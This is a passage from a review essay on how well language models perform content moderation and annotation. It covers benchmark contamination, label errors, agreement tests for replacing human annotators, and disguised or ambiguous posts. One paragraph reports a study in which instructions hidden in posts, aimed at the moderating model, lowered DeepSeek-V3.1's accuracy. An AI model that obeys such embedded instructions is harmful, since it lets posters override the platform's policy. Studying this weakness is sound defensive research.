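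They also had GPT-4o predict from the descriptions whether each bill passed, and it was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. They attribute this accuracy to leakage, but only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so answering "no" every time would have scored 92.6% and 94.0%. The exact completions are better evidence that GPT-4o was trained on the texts, but they do not show that it had memorized whether the bills passed.

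Even an exact completion can mislead when little text is missing. Anand tested seven open models on mathematics problems. When the prompt contained 60% of each problem, the usual similarity test flagged one model on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. When the prompt contained 80%, the models exactly completed 6.2% of problems from a contest held after all seven were released, often because the missing part was a stock phrase such as "Find m+n". They completed none of those problems exactly when the prompt contained 60% or less.

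Anand suggests leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete. Half of a 20-word tweet is only ten words, so the test is poorly suited to much of the text in this field. Bill descriptions are formulaic, so some of GPT-4o's 344 completions may have been good guesses.

The test can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers found that one mathematics model could exactly complete 54.6% of a well-known test set. Anand tested a further-trained version of that model and found that it recalled almost nothing beyond what unrelated models did. The newer version may still have benefited from seeing the test set after losing the ability to recite it, but nobody has shown this. Sainz and colleagues suggested the opposite, that a model gains no advantage from a dataset it cannot recite, but called this speculation.

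Other detection methods have similar problems. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) tested five on models whose exposure was known. The methods often disagreed, and all five struggled when the exposure came from later training on varied versions of the answers. A negative result from any one method is therefore weak evidence that a model was not exposed. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) used a method based on the probabilities a model assigns to a text's least likely words. It found nothing suspicious in four bias datasets, and the paper concludes that exposure was extremely unlikely. That conclusion is too confident, since Anand cites several studies in which methods of this type did little better than chance once the seen and unseen texts were properly matched.

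### Hate-speech datasets

There seems to be no audit of how many labels from the standard hate-speech and toxicity datasets current models have memorised. The best available evidence is indirect, because it covers the text of posts and not their labels. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested whether models could pick out original online posts containing queer slang from versions with a few words changed. The estimated share of memorised posts was 57% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 11% to 17% for two Llama models, and zero for Qwen3-32B. Models tested on the same old posts may therefore differ greatly in how many they have seen.

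*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) provides some evidence about labels, although the researchers were not looking for contamination. They combined 36 English hate-speech datasets, trained a four-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on separate items from nine of the datasets. The model averaged 70.3 across 17 tasks, while a prompted GPT-5-mini averaged 55.3. On one dataset that separates hateful, offensive and normal posts, the model scored 69.5 and GPT-5-mini scored 40.8.

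Most of that advantage presumably came from learning how each dataset's coders used their labels. A general model that had accidentally trained on the same labels would gain some of it too, and could then look better than a human who had only read the instructions. GPT-5-mini apparently gained little this way on these few datasets, because a model that had memorized the test labels should have scored far above 40.8. The same may not be true of other models or datasets.

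### Twenty-seven tasks from unpublished data

Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, avoided public test sets. They took 11 datasets from recent social science articles, all either password-protected or obtained directly from the researchers, and turned them into 27 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a Cold War document concerned military matters. They had GPT-4 label more than 200,000 texts, for about $420, and scored its labels against the human labels from the original studies.

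| | Lowest task | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

GPT-4's precision or recall was below 0.5 on nine of the tasks. The widest gap within a dataset was between two tasks with F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81, so testing GPT-4 on one would have revealed very little about its performance on the other. An experimenter who tested only three or four tasks could easily find GPT-4 excellent or useless, depending on which ones they picked.

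Pangakis and colleagues revised each codebook at most once, using one part of the data, and reported scores from the rest. This avoids tuning a prompt on the same items used to score it.

Keeping the datasets private protected the labels, but some of the texts were probably public, and the published articles describe the coding categories. The spread also can't show that contamination inflated earlier results, because these tasks differed from the earlier ones in many other ways. No new human raters labeled the texts, so it is unknown whether people would have found the same tasks hard. The low scores may partly reflect poor labels in the original studies.

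GPT-4 is long out of date, and most of these figures would probably be higher with current models. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), a later study of replicated annotation tasks, still found poor performance on many of them. Pangakis and colleagues advise researchers to check a model against expert labels on every new task. Ludwig and colleagues give the same advice because, in their applications to finance and politics, changing the model or the wording of the prompt could change the size of an estimated effect, and even its sign.

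### Leaving out contested items

Many studies score models only on the items on which their human coders agreed. Suppose coders agree on 70% of posts, and a model labels 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. A study that keeps only the agreed posts would report 95% accuracy, while the model's accuracy on all posts is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

The filter can also change whether the model or the human reviewer scores higher. In the table, an outside reviewer labels the same posts without having helped choose them, and a senior expert has settled the labels of the contested ones.

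| | Share of posts | Model | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 95% | 93% |
| Contested | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 84.5% | 87.6% |

The model leads by two points on the clear posts and trails by about three on all of them.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, models agreed with an author much less often on texts where the other two authors disagreed. In Gilardi and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT tended to be more accurate on tasks where the students agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.46).

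Unlike the outside reviewer, the coders who define the filter score 100% on the items they agree about, because their shared label is the reference. On a yes-or-no item that divides two coders, exactly one of them will match whatever label the expert chooses, so they average 50%. Over all the posts in the example, the coders would average 85%, almost the same as the model's 84.5%. Dropping the contested items would hide this similarity.

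The case for dropping contested items depends on why people disagreed. If the rule doesn't cover a post, there is no correct label, and scoring anyone on it adds noise. If one coder was tired or missed a slur, a more careful review could find the correct label, and the post belongs in the test. Researchers can't tell which happened from the disagreement alone. They can send the contested items to an expert, who is also allowed to answer "the rule does not say", and report how many items fall into each group.

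Dropping contested items from the test set is reasonable when the question is limited, such as whether a model can follow a clearly written rule at all. It is much harder to justify when the conclusion is about replacing moderators, because users keep posting contested material and nobody removes it before it reaches the model.

A platform could filter posts by how consistently the model labels them, which it can measure without knowing the right answers. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times, with some randomness in its output. It gave the same answer every time for 85.1% of texts, and its accuracy on those was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the rest. If a platform let the model decide the consistent cases and sent the others to people, the higher accuracy would apply to the cases the model decides, but the platform would also have to count the cost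 of reviewing the remaining 15%.

### Choosing clear rules

Researchers can make a test easier through their choice of rules as well as their choice of posts. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small moderation model, built at the company Zentropi, that decides whether a post breaks a given policy. The researchers trained it on contradictory policies to make it read each one closely. The same post might violate a strict hate-speech policy and be acceptable under a permissive one, so the model could not succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

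The method requires policies that give one clear answer for each post. Chakrabarti and colleagues required independent readers to agree with an F1 score of at least 0.9. They covered seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and excluded any rule that required judging whether a claim was true or what the writer intended.

There is a good case for testing models on rules that don't require them to judge intent. Frontline moderators already work under such rules, and a model that could follow them would be useful. But platforms can't always avoid judging intent. A threat may be a joke between friends, and someone may repeat a slur to complain about it. Scores on rules that leave out intent are weak evidence of how well a model would handle cases like these.

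The table gives the scores for CoPE and GPT-4o. Ethos is an external, public hate-speech dataset, and the other datasets are Zentropi's own.

| Test set | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Toxic speech | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
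| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o found only 17% of the harassment, although everything it flagged was correct according to the reference labels. It was less cautious on toxic speech, where more than a third of its flags were wrong. CoPE also had its worst result on harassment. The models disagreed badly with the reference labels in this one area even though the rules had been carefully selected to be clear. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not know whether harassment is hard to judge or their labels are inconsistent.

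No human raters took the test, so these scores can't show whether CoPE is better than a moderator.

### When a model helps write the answer key

The 0.9 agreement figure measures how consistently one tool labelled posts under two wordings of the same policy, not how well people agreed. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing the meaning. SafetyKit, a labelling tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both wordings. People reviewed only the posts on which the two labels differed, and revised the policy so that SafetyKit could apply it more accurately. They repeated this until the two sets of labels had an F1 above 0.9 against each other.

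This saves a lot of work and finds unclear passages. But a label went into the answer key without review whenever SafetyKit gave it under both wordings, so nobody would have noticed if the tool misread the rule the same way both times.

Suppose SafetyKit's two labels match on 900 of 1,000 posts but are wrong on 45 of them, and people label the other 100 correctly. A moderator who applies the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on those 45 posts and score 95.5%, while a model that shares the tool's misreadings could score 100%.

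A model from the same family as the tool doesn't necessarily agree with it, as GPT-4o's 17% recall on harassment shows. CoPE had a more direct advantage because it trained on labels from the process that also produced most of the test labels, although Chakrabarti and colleagues kept the test posts and some of the policies out of its training. CoPE led GPT-4o by four points on Zentropi's hate-speech set, but the two tied on Ethos, which has labels from elsewhere. LlamaGuard3, an older safety model, rose from 0.74 on Zentropi's set to 0.83 on Ethos, within a point of both. These results are what one would expect if the shared labelling process helped CoPE, but they don't prove that it did, because the policies also differed between the two sets.

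Zentropi could measure the problem cheaply by having people label a random sample of the matching posts without seeing SafetyKit's answers. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, the error rate among the matching posts would very likely be below 1%. Testing on Ethos avoids the circularity but brings back the risk of contamination, because the dataset has been public since at least 2022 and any of these models may have trained on its labels. Testing on new posts labelled by people who have not seen a model's answer would avoid both problems.

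## What agreement with imperfect labels can show

Almost every comparison of models with people scores them against labels that contain errors, and Zentropi's unreviewed labels are one example. How much these errors distort a rater's score depends on whether the rater makes the same ones.

### How label errors change a score

Suppose a rater answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a post breaks a rule, and is right on a share *a* of posts. The reference label is wrong on a share *e*. The rater and the reference match when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a post with a wrong label is no more likely than any other to mislead the rater, and

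observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.10, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. Errors in the labels lower the rater's score by nine percentage points, and even a perfect rater would score only 0.90.

Independent errors don't change how the raters rank, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The formula simplifies to e + a(1 − 2e), so with 10% label errors, each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.8 points to the score.

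Shared errors can change how raters rank. If the reference is wrong on 10% of posts, a rater who is right on 88% of posts and whose mistakes include all of the reference's errors disagrees with it on 2% of posts and scores 0.98. Agreement equals *a* − *e* + 2*s*, where *a* is the rater's accuracy, *e* is the reference's error rate, and *s* is the share of posts on which both are wrong.

| Rater | True accuracy | Errors shared with the labels | Score |
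|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Independent errors | 95% | 0.5% | 0.86 |
| Repeats every label error | 88% | 10% | 0.98 |

The least accurate of the three raters gets the highest score because that rater shares the most errors with the labels. At a given accuracy, each additional percentage point of shared errors raises the score by two points, and researchers rarely know how many errors are shared. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a rater with a score of 0.86 could have a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 96%.

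A higher score guarantees higher accuracy only if the lead is larger than 2e, or twice the share of labels that are wrong. ChatGPT led Gilardi and colleagues' crowdworkers by 25 points on average, so it was more accurate than they were if fewer than one in eight of the students' labels were wrong, whatever the pattern of errors. A three-point lead guarantees higher accuracy only if fewer than 1.5% of the labels are wrong, and few test sets are known to be that accurate.

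Human raters can score higher against imperfect labels if they learned the task in the same place as the labellers, because they may share the labellers' errors. Moderators from one office, for example, may all misread a rule in the same way. A model trained on labels from the same source can also score higher, because it learns the labellers' habits along with the rule. A general-purpose model that has only the written policy has fewer ways to pick up those habits, so noisy labels probably make it look worse than it is.

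### When experts settle the disputes

One remedy is to have experts recheck the items where a model and the existing label disagree. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* for four datasets about factual consistency, or whether a source text supports a given statement. Like moderation, this task requires a yes-or-no judgement about a text, though it is a different task.

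The researchers took 160 items from each dataset and combined the answers of four models, including GPT-4, each given four prompts. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed items separately, without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and discussed the items they disagreed on. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Disputed items, out of 160 | Models right | Original label right |
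|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 (62%) | 21 |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 28 | 13 (46%) | 15 |
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 (43%) | 36 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 (28%) | 26 |
| All four | 182 | 84 (46%) | 98 |

In one dispute, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016. The statement "She is the nominee in 2016" had originally been labelled inconsistent with the source, but the experts agreed with the models that it was consistent. The experts sided with the models more often when the models were confident, and did so in over two-thirds of the disputes in the highest confidence band. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised the labels would have repeated their errors.

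When a model disagrees with a label, how often raters side with the model over the label varies a lot. In Kumar and colleagues' Reddit test, raters sided with GPT-3.5 in only about a quarter of the disagreements they reviewed.

Nahum and colleagues did not recheck the 458 items on which the models and the label agreed. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the models' answer, so the models' combined accuracy could only rise. It rose from about 72% to 85%. If the shared answer was wrong on 5% of the unchecked items, the true figure would be about 81%. They could have estimated this error rate by checking a random sample of those items.

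The experts were not perfectly reliable either. They agreed on 76% of items before their discussion and 93% after it.

Correcting the labels also reversed the order of two models. DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the researchers had trained on other items from the same four datasets, was 76% accurate on the original labels, ahead of GPT-4 at 73%. On the corrected labels, DeBERTa fell to 73% and GPT-4 rose to 83%. On the researchers' ranking measure, DeBERTa dropped from second to eighth of nine models, and GPT-4 rose from third to first. This change is consistent with DeBERTa having learned the labellers' mistakes.

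GPT-4 had an advantage here because the labels for expert review were chosen partly using its answers. GPT-4o's answers weren't used this way, and its score still rose from 74% to 83%. Training on noisy labels doesn't always cause visible harm. A version of DeBERTa first trained on a related task scored 87% on both sets of labels.

### The alternative annotator test

Adjudication needs experts, but many projects have only a few ordinary annotators who sometimes disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model could replace one of them. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and the paper suggests using 50 to 100 items.

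1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the person left out. Whoever has more matches is closer to the group. If they have equally many, both get credit.
3. Work out the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
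4. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's share, because the model is cheaper. The model wins if its share is higher than the result by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a stricter threshold for significance to allow for the number of comparisons.
6. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three moderators label 100 posts. The model's labels are closer than the first moderator's to those of the other two on 12 posts, the first moderator's are closer on 17, and they tie on 71. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.83 and the moderator's is 0.88. With a margin of ε = 0.2, the model wins easily (p ≈ 0.003), although the moderator was closer more often. With ε = 0.15, the p-value is about 0.03, which is too high after correcting for three comparisons. If the other two moderators had the same results, the model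 would beat all three at ε = 0.2 and none at ε = 0.15.

The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of ε. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Above 0.3, the four models they examined passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 they failed on nearly every one. The margin is larger for experts because their labels cost more, so a model saves more by replacing them. But this gives the model the most leeway against the most skilled people. Experts also tend to agree more with each other, which makes them harder to beat and partly offsets that leeway.

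With three annotators and a yes-or-no question, the model can score lower than an annotator only on items where all three agree. If they split two to one, the model scores higher than the dissenter by joining the majority. If it sides with the dissenter, it ties with all three annotators, even when the dissenter has read the policy correctly.

A low base rate causes a more serious problem. In a sample of 100 posts with three clear violations, a model that flags nothing ties with each moderator on 97 posts and loses on three. Its deficit of 0.03 is well within the smallest recommended margin, so it would pass. Similarly, when the researchers tested models on rating summaries, Mistral 7B passed on consistency largely because it gave the top score about as often as the human experts, who had given it to 89% of the summaries. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test in which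 rare labels count as much in total as common ones. In the example above, weighting would raise the deficit to 0.5, and the model would fail. Anyone who applies the test to a random sample of posts needs the weighted version.

They tested six models on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None of the datasets concerned moderation. The closest to it in form was a set of yes-or-no questions about how climate articles frame their subject, which four trained coders had answered. With ε set to 0.15, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models each beat all four coders.

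The dataset closest in subject to content moderation contained replies to questions from queer teenagers, which experts had rated for qualities such as sensitivity and completeness. Only the two GPT models passed overall. When the researchers tested the ten qualities separately, every model passed on sensitivity and every model failed on four others, often those that required more emotional or contextual understanding. A platform that ran one test on its whole policy could miss a similar difference between a model's results on spam and on harassment.

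### Moderators who label different posts

The alternative annotator test compares the model with one named person at a time, so each person must have labelled many of the same items as the others. But moderators on a large platform mostly work through different queues. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that requires several labels per item but no record of who gave them.

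The test draws several hundred random samples of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each item. In each sample, it replaces one of the three labels with the model's and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. Alpha may fall by up to a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha), so a human alpha of 0.70 may drop to 0.67 when the model's labels are included. The model passes if the drop stays within this limit in at least 95% of the samples. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, a model that flags nothing no longer passes easily.

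Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, 71 pairs (35%) passed. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, 95 pairs (47%) passed. The often-quoted "about half" is therefore a best case, and picking the best of several results also increases the chance of a lucky pass.

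Three of the datasets resemble moderation. In the table, each of the 11 text models uses its best prompt, and ε is 0.1 for the older test.

| Dataset | What people judged | Human alpha | Passed the alternative annotator test | Passed AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | Severity of abuse in chatbot conversations | 0.72 | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | cannot be applied | 0 of 11 |
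| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 9 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

The hate-speech result is the most relevant to moderation and the least encouraging, but it is weaker evidence against the models than their failures suggest. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked examples in its prompt, the mixed panel's alpha was 0.51, against 0.53 for people alone, which is within the allowed loss of about 0.05. Gemini still failed because 300 items were too few to rule out a larger loss, so a fail doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse than a person.

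The choice of test greatly affects the results on DICES-350, where more than twice as many models passed the older test as the newer one. Across the nine datasets where both tests could be used, they gave different results in 26 of 94 cases. Human agreement on DICES-350 is 0.2, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their test. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.

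A model can also pass the test for the whole pool of annotators but fail it for a group within that pool. The researchers divided the DICES-350 annotators into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, and reran the test within each. Of the four models that had passed, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators. The test does not determine whether such differences are errors or legitimate disagreements about values.

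The best evidence that AltRA-Test works on real data comes from a set of photographs with known contents, such as cats and trucks. People labelled 94% of them correctly on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But because people were right nearly all the time, these results can't show how the test performs when most annotators are wrong.

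### When the annotators share a mistake

Suppose a platform's policy lets people use a slur about themselves, but all three of its moderators remove such posts because of a badly written training slide. These posts make up 10% of the test set, and the moderators label everything else correctly. A model that applies the policy perfectly will disagree with all three moderators on those posts. Its deficit in the alternative annotator test will be exactly 0.1, so with ε = 0.1 it would normally fail however many posts the platform used. A model that had learned the moderators' mistake would tie with them on every post and pass. The perfect model would also fail AltRA-Test, which allows no losses when the moderators never disagree with each other.

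Calderon and colleagues prove that, on questions with a fixed set of labels, a model gets the best possible score on their scale by reproducing the annotators' majority vote, whether or not the majority is right. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. Passing such a test is therefore evidence that replacing a person with the model would leave the labels about as consistent as before, but it is not evidence that the labels follow the policy.

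Omar and colleagues simulated a milder form of shared error. For each item they chose one wrong answer in advance, and when a simulated rater made a mistake, there was at least a 50% chance that it would be that answer. AltRA-Test accepted a model that was worse than the humans only 2% of the time. When only the humans had this tendency, the rate was again 2%, compared with 18% for the older test. This is reassuring about errors that people make independently and that happen to look alike. But a bad training slide makes everyone get the same items wrong, while the simulated raters made mistakes on different items, so their majority was usually right.

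Finding such a mistake requires a label from outside the group. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for projects with a single trusted expert, which compares how often the model and an ordinary annotator agree with the expert. It suits a platform whose policy writers can label a few hundred posts. The model can still pass because the annotators are poor, so the researchers advise publishing how the annotators were trained and how well they agreed.

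### From labels to research conclusions

Researchers usually want labels in order to answer another question, such as whether harassment is more common in posts that mention women. A model that labels posts accurately overall can still give the wrong answer to that question.

Suppose 10% of posts are harassment, both among 1,000 that mention women and among 1,000 that don't. A model catches 90% of the harassment in each group, but it wrongly flags 6% of the harmless posts that mention women and 2% of the harmless posts that don't. It labels 95% of all the posts correctly. Yet its labels give harassment rates of 14.4% for posts that mention women and 10.8% for the others, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.015) even though the true rates are equal.

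Errors that affect both groups equally tend to hide real differences. If the true rates are 14% and 10%, perfect labels would give p ≈ 0.006. Labels from a model that catches 80% of the harassment and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in both groups would give rates of 15.5% and 12.5%. The p-value would then be about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researcher would report no significant difference.

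Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. Three of the tasks were about hate speech, and 11 used texts from Gilardi and colleagues' experiment. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses a social scientist might have, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each model's labels, and counted how often the conclusion changed.

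About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about 50% with the smallest. These figures average two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and one for those where they did. A researcher who ignored the data and always answered "no difference" would also score 50% on this measure. The smallest models were no better than that, while the best were useful but still unreliable. This average ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and framing. Even when a model's labels revealed a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by 41% to 77% on average.

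Results close to the threshold for significance were the least reliable, with error rates near 70%. The model's accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in the risk of error, and the wording of the prompt less than 1%. A researcher who wanted a particular result could get it by trying different combinations of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one reversed its direction. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, so some would have given wrong results by chance. This is a good reason to choose the model and prompt before looking at the results, as Baumann and colleagues recommend.

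These figures don't show that people would have done better, because no second group of people labelled the same texts. A second group would also have changed some conclusions, especially those near the threshold. The team dropped items on which the annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as free of error, so some of the models' "wrong" conclusions may be right. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind current ones, and a limit of 20 tokens (a few words) left them no room to reason.

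The team also found that the risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed more. This is less surprising given that dropping the disputed items had already removed most of the differences in agreement between tasks.

Many researchers do not guard against these errors. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using models for this work and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. Of those 85, 48 did not mention checking the model's labels.

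### Correcting the result with human labels

A researcher can keep the model's labels and use a smaller set of human ones to correct the final estimate. In its simplest form, the model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the average difference between them on the sample becomes the correction:

corrected rate = model's rate on all posts + (human rate − model's rate) on the sample

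Suppose a model flags 12.6% of 10,000 posts. In a random sample of 500, it flags 60 posts and trained reviewers flag 45, a difference of three percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 12.6% gives a corrected rate of 9.6%. If the model and the reviewers disagreed on 25 of the 500 posts, the margin of error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 points for the reviewers' 500 labels alone. The 10,000 model labels make the estimate only somewhat more precise despite their number, and the gain shrinks as disagreement increases.

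Baumann and colleagues tested two more elaborate methods. Design-based supervised learning uses a random sample, as in the example, and extends the correction to regressions. Confidence-driven inference has people label more of the items that the language model is likely to get wrong. A second, simpler model predicts which items those are, partly from the language model's stated confidence.

Both methods brought false discoveries down to about the intended rate, but they increased the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Adding human labels to the model's labels without correction left false discoveries at 30% to 40%.

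Using 100 human labels and no model gave a false discovery rate of about 10%, which the researchers present as better than using 100,000 model labels. The advantage is limited, because a study of 100 texts rarely finds any significant difference, real or false. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, compared with 31% for the best models' uncorrected labels. A team that can collect 1,000 careful labels and has a single question to answer may do better without a model. A platform that wants to track dozens of violation types every week would need far more human labels to work without one.

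All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the reviewers in the example had been removing posts that the policy allows, the corrected 9.6% would include their mistake, even if the model had applied the policy correctly.

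## Adversarial and ambiguous cases

Posts can be hard to moderate for four different reasons:

- The writer has disguised a violation to get it past the moderator.
- The post looks like a violation but isn't one, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.
- The meaning depends on who is speaking, as with a slur that members of a group use among themselves.
- Reasonable people read the rule differently.

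Disguised posts, look-alikes and posts whose label depends on the speaker usually have a right answer, although the text alone may not be enough to determine it. When a rule can be read two ways, there may be no right answer until someone with authority over the rule chooses a reading.

Most studies of adversarial or ambiguous posts score only models. A low score shows that the posts were hard for the model, but they may be just as hard for people. A study can show that people handle these posts better only if it scores people on the same posts.

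### Disguised wording

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short sentences, some with altered spellings, that test for known weaknesses of hate-speech detectors. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. The study included no human raters, but a perfect rater would have scored less than five percentage points above any of the models.

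One of the models, Hy4 Preview, missed 32 hateful statements about women, nine of them with altered spellings. It tended to miss an altered sentence when it had also missed the plain version (a correlation of 0.55), so the spelling was often not the reason. Wang and Song took 325 hateful sentences and changed only the group named in each. Hy4 missed the version about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the versions about six other groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points. Hy4's explanation described a sentence about not being able to stand "women like you" as personal dislike, but the model labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Human moderators may also miss hate speech about women more often, but this test could not show whether they do.

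More detailed instructions may help a little with disguised posts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which scored models against existing labels, found that fuller definitions of hate speech slightly improved older models' scores on altered spellings and also helped with irony and coded language.

These results probably overstate the models' performance. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so its sentences may be in their training data. A fixed set of sentences also can't reproduce the way a person evading moderation can keep changing a post until it stays up. The disguised post still has to make sense to its intended readers, which should help a human moderator who knows the community, though no study here measured that advantage.

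A post can also contain instructions aimed at the model. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested such instructions on DeepSeek-V3.1. Simple attacks had little effect, but the most effective kind lowered the model's average F1 across violation types from 0.57 to 0.42. On a second task, a different attack lowered F1 only from 0.60 to 0.58. The study did not test people, but this weakness is very likely specific to models, because a human moderator has no reason to obey a post.

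### Quoting abuse in order to condemn it

Offensive language that attacks no protected group is easy to mistake for hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), such posts made up an average of 38% of the tweets that AI detectors ranked as most likely to be hateful across several languages. Posts that repeat hateful words to counter them are even harder to distinguish from hate speech.

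Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on replies that experts had written to hateful statements. GPT-4 wrongly called 8.9% of the replies hateful. The researchers then added to the prompt an explanation of the difference between using words and mentioning them, worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly called hateful fell to 1.55%, but the share of hateful statements GPT-4 caught also fell, from 80.0% to 77.6%. If both kinds of error matter equally, the new prompt is better unless hateful statements outnumber such replies by more than about three to one.

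GPT-4's errors also varied with the group under discussion. It wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people and under 1% of those that defended migrants. It also seemed to wrongly flag replies with quotation marks more often than others (29% against 7%), but the 29% could be just two replies out of seven, which would be very little evidence.

Gligorić and colleagues did not ask people to rate the replies. They cite earlier research in which people also had trouble telling whether someone was mentioning a fact or stating an opinion. The experts who wrote the replies considered them acceptable, so the reference labels are reasonable, but an ordinary moderator might not have reached 1.55% either.

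A model may recognise a quotation and still flag it. The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use and 4.5% of those it had correctly identified as mentions. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still gave the quoted words as the reason for flagging. MiniMax was in effect applying a stricter rule than HateCheck's, and some platforms might want that rule.

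Sometimes a model's answer is counted as an error because the reference label is wrong. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) merged ten datasets into one large test with two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". They put non-derogatory uses of slurs, and words with a harmless second meaning, in the unsafe class. In another part of the data, a tweet about having eaten yellow snow as a child is labelled unsafe. OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's LlamaGuard both classified that tweet as safe, which counted as an error for each.

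The two tools had F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.74 on this test, compared with an average of 0.92 on synthetic sentences. Machlovi and colleagues conclude that the tools struggle with human-labelled material. Their own model, SafePhi, scored 0.89, but they had trained it on labels from the same datasets, so some of its lead probably comes from learning how those datasets use the word "unsafe". They did not test human moderators, who would also have been marked wrong for allowing the yellow snow example.

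### Reclaimed slurs

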